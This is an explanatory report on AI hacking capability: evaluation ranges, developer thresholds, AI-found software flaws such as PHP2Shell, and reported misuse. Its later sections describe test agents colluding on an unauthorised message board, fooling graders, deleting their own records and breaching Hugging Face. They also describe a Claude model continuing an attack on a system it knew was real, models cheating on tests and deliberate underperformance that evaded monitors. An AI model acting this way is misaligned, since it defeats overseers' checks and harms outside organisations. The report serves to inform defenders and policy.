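The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than a count of fully completed attempts, because an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. But the steps are not equally hard. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches.

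AISI has since tested two open Chinese models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI says that it and its American counterpart also tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes.

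In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

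The puzzles have become too easy to settle the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When a model solves nearly everything, the researchers can't tell at what length it would start to fail, so the latest estimates are very uncertain at the upper end.

The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The older trend is more reliable than this uncertainty might suggest, since leaving out any single model moves the 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI also calculates a similar rate, 4.2 months, from software tasks tested by METR, a research organisation.

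A model that does well on separate puzzles will not necessarily do as well at a whole attack. If an attack has five stages and a model gets through each 80% of the time, it gets through all five only about 33% of the time, unless it can retry. A real attacker often can retry, but each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice.

### What makes the tests too easy

The Last Ones has no security staff and no software to detect intruders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says the results show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

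The one published measure of stealth suggests that this omission matters. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, gave it 22 narrow tasks in three areas. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. In evading detection, which undefended ranges don't require, the rate was 52%, barely higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. With so few tasks, though, the result is only weak evidence.

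Testers also commonly switch off the safeguards in a model's public version to measure what the model can do. This is the right choice if someone might steal the model or get around its safeguards, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs that monitor conversations should catch some of the requests that a model doesn't refuse.

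Open models offer much less protection. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. It estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap held, an open model about as good as the April version of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. AISI warned against extrapolating this way, because open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

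A model can also score highly on tests built from published flaws because the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even on its lowest reasoning setting. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI concluded that the score might be inflated and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memory doesn't explain the whole improvement.

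Models also sometimes break the rules of a test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's runs. Testers may count a forbidden shortcut as a success unless they check how the model got the flag.

### What makes the scores too low

AISI's estimates of task length come from a test that limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate an estimate. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but the resulting estimates understate what new models can do, because those models make better use of large numbers of tokens.

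Runs on The Last Ones are limited to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI put the price at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An expert's 20 hours would cost far more. A model that finished 7% of the time would need about 15 attempts per success on average, which an attacker could afford if nobody noticed the failures.

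AISI also uses a simple "scaffold", the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. A criminal group or a government could build a better one, or train a model specifically for hacking. OpenAI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. This weakens the argument that a low score proves a model is harmless, though it is not evidence that Astra held back in the hacking tests, because here it was following instructions.

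Many older tests can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's internal puzzles were useful in 2025, when scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, as Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired them, along with CVE-Bench, because its models had nearly reached the maximum score.

### Harder targets

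The obvious remedy is to test models on real products, as Irregular's FrontierCyber does. It gives a model a goal and current software and hardware, with no planted weakness. Irregular graded the 226 challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
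| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the people who set them did not predict very well what a model would find difficult, which is a reason for caution about the elite challenges too. Astra's failure on all seven elite challenges is consistent with a real limit on its ability, but seven are too few to show where that limit is. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place).

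AISI spent five months building a tougher network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The network belongs to an imaginary company that does confidential research, and it has a single login system, a separate computer for the administrator and encrypted internal traffic. The model has to obtain the encrypted version of the administrator's password. These details come from a Guardian report that the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

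AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. In December, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it was able to finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

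Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, so this model is reliable on this network. The results for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones did not support that conclusion. But both Astra models had an unintended advantage. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a set-up mistake gave them extra access to internal systems at the start, though no passwords. They began as if someone had already broken in. AISI plans to correct this and also to test models from outside the network.

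Zero Energy is hardened, but it had no security team, real users or cloud services, so the test could not show whether Astra would have escaped notice for 15 hours. AISI still thinks the results understate what the models can do, because the models used methods it had not seen from an AI before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added that the simulated network was probably better defended than many real ones. If so, the lack of a security team matters less when applying the results to small companies, many of which don't have one either.

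No one has yet published results from a range with active defenders. AISI said in April and May 2026 that it was working on ranges with live monitoring and response. The closest test so far was an exercise on AISI's own research platform, a defended cloud system. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in a copy of the platform, and AISI reports that they found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because staff directed the models and nobody tried to stop them, the exercise shows that models can help defenders find weak points, but it doesn't show that they can get past a security team.

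### Whether AI helps human attackers

All of these tests measure what a model does alone, but most attacks still involve people. Researchers could measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, by randomly assigning people to attack the same range with or without a model. There appears to be no published trial of this kind.

The nearest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), is much weaker. It compared the performance of one beginner, who was given an AI hacking tool, with that of 29 people who had entered the same competition the year before. The study lasted almost a year, so the beginner was also learning during it. With one person and no random assignment, it can't separate the tool's effect from the person's talent, practice or motivation.

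A controlled trial could feasibly compare hackers working with and without a model. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), researchers recruited hackers for two-day exercises to break into a simulated business network and steal data. One group attacked a network with added features meant to influence their behaviour, and a control group attacked the same network without them. Giving one group a model instead would also show whether it helps beginners more than experts, which a test of the model alone can't do.

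Research on biological weapons shows why such trials are worth running. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several trials. In one, 57 novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, and those with a model were about four times as accurate as those without one. In another, 153 novices did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve results on the main measure, although it helped a little with intermediate steps. The first trial alone would probably lead someone to overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

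The gap may be smaller in hacking, because the work is done on a computer and the model can do it directly. If a model can take over a network by itself, a beginner with unrestricted access to the model needs to do little more than choose a target and start the model. The ranges therefore give a rough idea of the uplift for beginners. They are less informative about experts, who could already take over a weak network without AI. A model might save experts days or be no faster than their usual tools.

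### Developers' thresholds

Developers use these tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

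- It can find zero-days of all levels of severity and build working exploits for them, without human help, in many hardened and critical real-world systems.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because it could do damage from inside the company.

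OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model two days later with limits on its hacking abilities. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. The passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* place both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical.

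The strongest evidence for Astra's rating came from trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and took control of the computer running it. This took 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours against the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

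These results seem to conflict with Irregular's, which showed no success against fully hardened targets. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI ran Astra at its highest effort with up to 64 helper agents, and that the two companies define "hardened" differently. OpenAI's wording is also open to interpretation, since one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The later results on Zero Energy fit the second condition better, except that nobody was defending the network.

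The Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. That setback makes the rating more believable, although a reputation for having the most powerful model is also good publicity. Outsiders can't yet check the browser and operating-system results, because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws.

Other developers have set different thresholds. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research, but listed hacking only as an ability to keep investigating. A company can still restrict a model without a formal threshold. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google both reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers with special access.

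Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what the public cares about than a score on a simulated network. But without trials that measure how much a model helps human attackers, the company has to estimate that help from tests in which the model works alone.

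## Flaws that models have found in real software

When a model finds a new flaw in real software, contamination can't explain its success, because nobody had published the answer. Contamination might explain success with known flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that when they gave Anthropic's model known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published guides to exploiting them. The people who maintain the software can also check a new flaw themselves, and they have no reason to favour the company that built the model.

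Even so, a list of confirmed flaws leaves out the searches that found nothing, so it doesn't tell us how often a model succeeds.

### From a suspicion to a patch

In Anthropic's searches, the model first rates each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code to identify possible flaws, then runs the program on an isolated computer to test whether they are real.

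The next step is to reproduce the flaw, or make it happen again on demand. This is easiest with memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its own area of memory, because a standard tool detects them automatically. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password, are harder to confirm. The program doesn't crash, so the checker has to know what the program was supposed to do.

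Triage means sorting the findings by severity. At Anthropic, another copy of the model discards the trivial ones, and human contractors check the most serious before anyone contacts the maintainers. The finder then reports the flaw privately so the maintainers have time to patch it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic publishes the details after at most 135 days.

Many maintainers are volunteers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises them to answer a report quickly even if they have nothing substantial to say, and its sample reply includes "I maintain this project in my spare time". After maintainers release a patch, everyone who runs the software still has to install it.

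### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws, had discovered a memory error in the database program SQLite. Google said it believed this was the "first public example" of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software, ITPro reported. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw. According to SecurityWeek, the error was in an unreleased version of SQLite, so no users were at risk.

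The next flaw that Big Sleep found in SQLite mattered more because, according to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers knew about it and they might soon have used it. Google's threat analysts supplied intelligence that guided the search. SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw in late June 2025.

For a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, the US military research agency DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch the flaws without human help. After the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the systems had found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier.

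DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower figures for the same final, with 54 of 70 planted flaws found (77%) and 43 patched (61%). Dividing 54 and 43 by 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, gives the higher percentages. Either way, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the average cost of one successful submission, not the cost per flaw, since several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That is still well below the largest rewards that companies pay for reports of serious flaws, but it excludes the wages of the people who built the systems.

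The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java programs and for none of the six in C, the language of most operating systems. DARPA then offered the finalists bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The finalists had found 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The company could describe only a few of them because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings.

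| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine from a distance | No access to data |
| FFmpeg, which decodes video | 16 years | Write a few bytes in the wrong place | A working exploit would be difficult |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control without a password | Only affects machines that run a file-sharing service |
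| An unnamed program that separates customers in a cloud data centre | Not given | Write to the memory of the host computer | The model could not build a working exploit |

The FreeBSD case is the most serious. Asked to look for flaws and write exploits, the model took several hours to find the flaw and build an exploit that gave complete control, with no further human help. Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with human guidance.

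The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which one it would be. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars.

Mythos Preview's largest improvement was in writing exploits. Anthropic gave it the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had discovered, which Firefox's makers had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic says the model also got through complete browser defences with some help from the company's researchers, but it has not published the details.

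On Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control. This falls well short of being able to break into any system, although a thief with a stolen password would start with the same access.

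### Counting flaws

Anthropic first claimed "thousands" of serious flaws. It based this estimate on 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the findings that look most serious, so the rest could contain more mistakes.

About 50 organisations got early access to the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, raised the company's count to more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, including those its partners had found. The other figures in the table come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and longform.social.

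| Project Glasswing by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical flaws found, according to Anthropic | more than 10,000 |
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 |
| Reported flaws with a confirmed patch | 97 |
| High or critical flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Only 6% of the reported flaws had been patched, and only 14% of the serious ones. Maintainers need time, so a low rate this soon after the reports doesn't mean that the flaws were imaginary. But outsiders can check only the published part of the list, and they have to take the word of Anthropic and its partners for the largest number in the table. Anthropic posted digital fingerprints of its reports on some unpublished findings. It can use these later to prove that it had the documents in April, though Carlini and colleagues note that the fingerprints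 prove nothing about the contents.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". He also called it "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public list after five months. It found many discrepancies, including misleading dates, but concluded that such tools are "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

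AISLE, a security firm with a competing product, argued that small, cheap models find the same flaws when someone shows them the right code. If so, withholding Mythos Preview from the public gives defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests. But finding the right code is much of the task. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, one of them flawed, and a small model always recognises the flawed part but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. It would pass AISLE's kind of test every time, but a search of the whole program would produce about 100 false alarms along with the one real flaw.

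Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. It says Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". The published evidence that Mythos Preview is a large advance is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws, and it compares the model only with Anthropic's older ones.

### Flaws in encryption software

Mythos Preview also found flaws in some of the most popular cryptography libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use for encryption. According to Carlini and colleagues, some of these flaws would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, or decrypt private messages. AISLE said that its system had found all 12 of the flaws fixed in January 2026 in OpenSSL, the library that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

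None of this means that a model broke the ciphers. A browser that accepts a forged certificate will encrypt a password correctly but send it to a thief. A library can also misuse a sound cipher. AES often works by producing a stream of secret digits, which the sender adds to the message. If the message is 314 and the secret digits are 592, adding each pair of digits and dropping any tens gives 806. The secret digits have to be new for each message, but a faulty library reuses them for a second message, 271, which becomes 763. An eavesdropper who can guess the first message, perhaps a standard greeting, subtracts it from 806 digit by digit to get 592, then subtracts 592 from 763 the same way to read the second message.

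The eavesdropper in this example doesn't attack AES itself, so a patch to the library protects future messages, though not those that have already leaked. A break of AES would affect every program that uses it, even those that use it correctly, and the world would need a new cipher.

### Reports that maintainers have to read

AI makes false reports of software flaws as easy to write as true ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, complained for much of 2025 about convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026. Stenberg has since described better reports from people who used AI to find real errors.

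Valid and invalid reports now arrive together. The security team for PHP, a programming language for websites, published 15 flaws between July and late October 2026. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), the team also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Not all of these were false, since duplicates can describe real flaws, but someone had to read each one.

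Good reports also create work, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. OpenAI says its programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, tries to reduce the burden by having engineers check the findings first and help write the fixes.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites use PHP, including those built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. The main problem arises when PHP runs out of memory in the middle of a task. It then jumps straight to its clean-up code, which treats half-written data as complete.

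Different news outlets credited the discovery to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the security company Wiz or a smaller company called Calif. According to the PHP Foundation's own account, which @IT summarises, a developer working for the foundation noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody could see a practical way to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports that the foundation later called the delay a "structural failure". The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

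On 11 August 2026, Calif reported a working attack based on the same underlying problem, and OpenAI independently reported the cause. Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. Calif's researchers used AI, but a human decided where to look, building on a similar flaw from 2004, as a consultant explains in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Models helped Wiz study the crashes, refine the attack and test the patches, according to *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (Pragya, 2026).

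AI's main contribution to finding these flaws was to take a problem that people already knew about, but had set aside as too hard to exploit, and turn it into a working attack. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes the Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik, who said no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Other projects have also put off fixing flaws that looked impractical to attack, and they can no longer rely on that difficulty to keep attackers out.

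### Who gets there first

Defenders now get first access to the strongest models. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and OpenAI reserves its specialised hacking models for approved security work. The head start may be short, since AISI estimated that open models were only months behind. It also helps little until flaws are patched, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

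Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. Fuzzers also helped attackers at first, but developers now use them routinely, which has made software safer. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds the crash, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit. This makes the period between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous.

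A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws in Linux that developers had already fixed. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled person has typically needed days or weeks to exploit each flaw.

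Someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) on 17 October, four days before the patch was released. Amazon doesn't know how they learned of the flaws. The flaws' reference numbers leaked on 20 October, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that another company released patched software more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it. VulnCheck had a working exploit about two days after the official release, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

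Users were much slower to update. After nearly a week, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). About 60 million more did not reveal their version. The count of vulnerable services is probably too high, since some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number.

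IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million of the services ran PHP versions so old that the developers no longer issue finished updates for them. By then, the daily number of newly patched services had fallen from about 4.3 million to 346,000. Even if that rate fell no further, patching the rest would take another three months.

These conditions seemed to make a disaster likely, and governments acted as if they expected one. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Australia's cyber security agency shut down the website that carried its advice. Cloudflare recorded millions of attempted attacks. However, about a third of the PHP2Shell traffic that Fastly examined came from tools that identified themselves as defensive checks.

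By mid-November, ITPro had reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose owners had left the administrator's page open to the internet. The attack is hard to carry out on a live server, partly because the attacker needs to know exactly which version of PHP the server runs. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one researcher recorded 35 successful takeovers of honeypot servers, which he had set up to favour the attacker.

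The count may rise. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins "usually surface weeks or months later". The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works reliably on ordinary servers. If criminals build an equivalent, the millions of unpatched servers will be much easier targets than they were in October.

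## Attacks in the world: reported misuse, test agents that reached real systems and breach counts

Evidence on real attacks comes from three kinds of report. Developers describe spies and criminals who misused their models. These accounts show how attackers work with AI but not what they could have done without it. Test reports describe agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that broke into real systems with no criminal directing them. Breach statistics show whether attacks are becoming more common, but they seldom show why.

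### Spies and criminals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, including some at major technology companies and government agencies.

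Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the total time was at most about 14%. But time is a poor measure of how much the attack depended on Claude, because a skilled team without AI might have broken into the same organisations more slowly. Anthropic had no such team to compare with.

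Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It may be a smaller obstacle with newer models, which do much better on hacking tests than Claude did in 2025.

Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had shared too little technical evidence. Security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none for this campaign, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised it for that. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the free, widely available tools that the group mostly used. Anthropic says it notified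 victims and the authorities, so the lack of indicators is no reason to think it invented the campaign. But without them, outsiders could not check Anthropic's account or find further victims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, does list indicators for several operations. One of these operations is a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group known for spying on Western governments. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

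In this campaign, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and rewrote any that was recognised. Identifying a tool used to slow attackers down, because someone had to build a new one. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. Microsoft reported in July 2026 on part of the same activity, in which the attackers targeted hotel guests, so the evidence for the attacks doesn't come from Anthropic alone. But only Anthropic can see what the attackers asked Claude to do.

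AI mainly helped criminals work faster. Anthropic banned several operators whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one intrusion, the attackers started with a single stolen access token, a digital pass that proves someone has logged in, and took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, the attackers broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

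Ordinary scripts can also copy data quickly. The model's contribution was probably making sense of unfamiliar systems, which Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood.

One French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement. The campaign lasted a month and used AI access stolen from paying customers.

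Anthropic argues that, until recently, campaigns like this would have needed a team of skilled people. That is plausible for the search engine, which took a lot of programming, but less clear for the break-ins. Some websites are easy targets, and nobody knows how many of the 42 organisations the activist could have entered with ordinary tools.

Some of the attackers were also more experienced than they sound. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "two Chinese undergraduates" whose project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In Anthropic's account, the students were only two of the group's operators. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

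Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its caveats limit the claim. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers got in through familiar means such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. They also used Anthropic's weaker models, not Mythos or the similar Claude Fable, which have extra safeguards against hacking.

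These cases are good evidence that AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but weak evidence that it enables attackers to break into well-run networks. A criminal with a stronger model may be able to do more than these cases show.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to make malware or other attack tools. This sample is broader than a few notable cases, but someone who asks a model for malware may never attack anyone with it.

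### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* summarises a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack, which let them run their own code on several of Hugging Face's servers.

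The agents were trying to score well on the test. They worked together on several projects to fool the program that marked it, and found ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress attributed the incident to roughly 200 impossible tasks that the researchers had set. Because the agents shared what they found, the figure of 700 shows how far the behaviour spread but doesn't mean that each agent could have broken in alone.

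The breach led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed six runs in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner.

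The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised that the system was real and continued the attack.
- Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos series, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
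- An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic itself warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the runs probably never brought a model into contact with the outside world, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can reach one.

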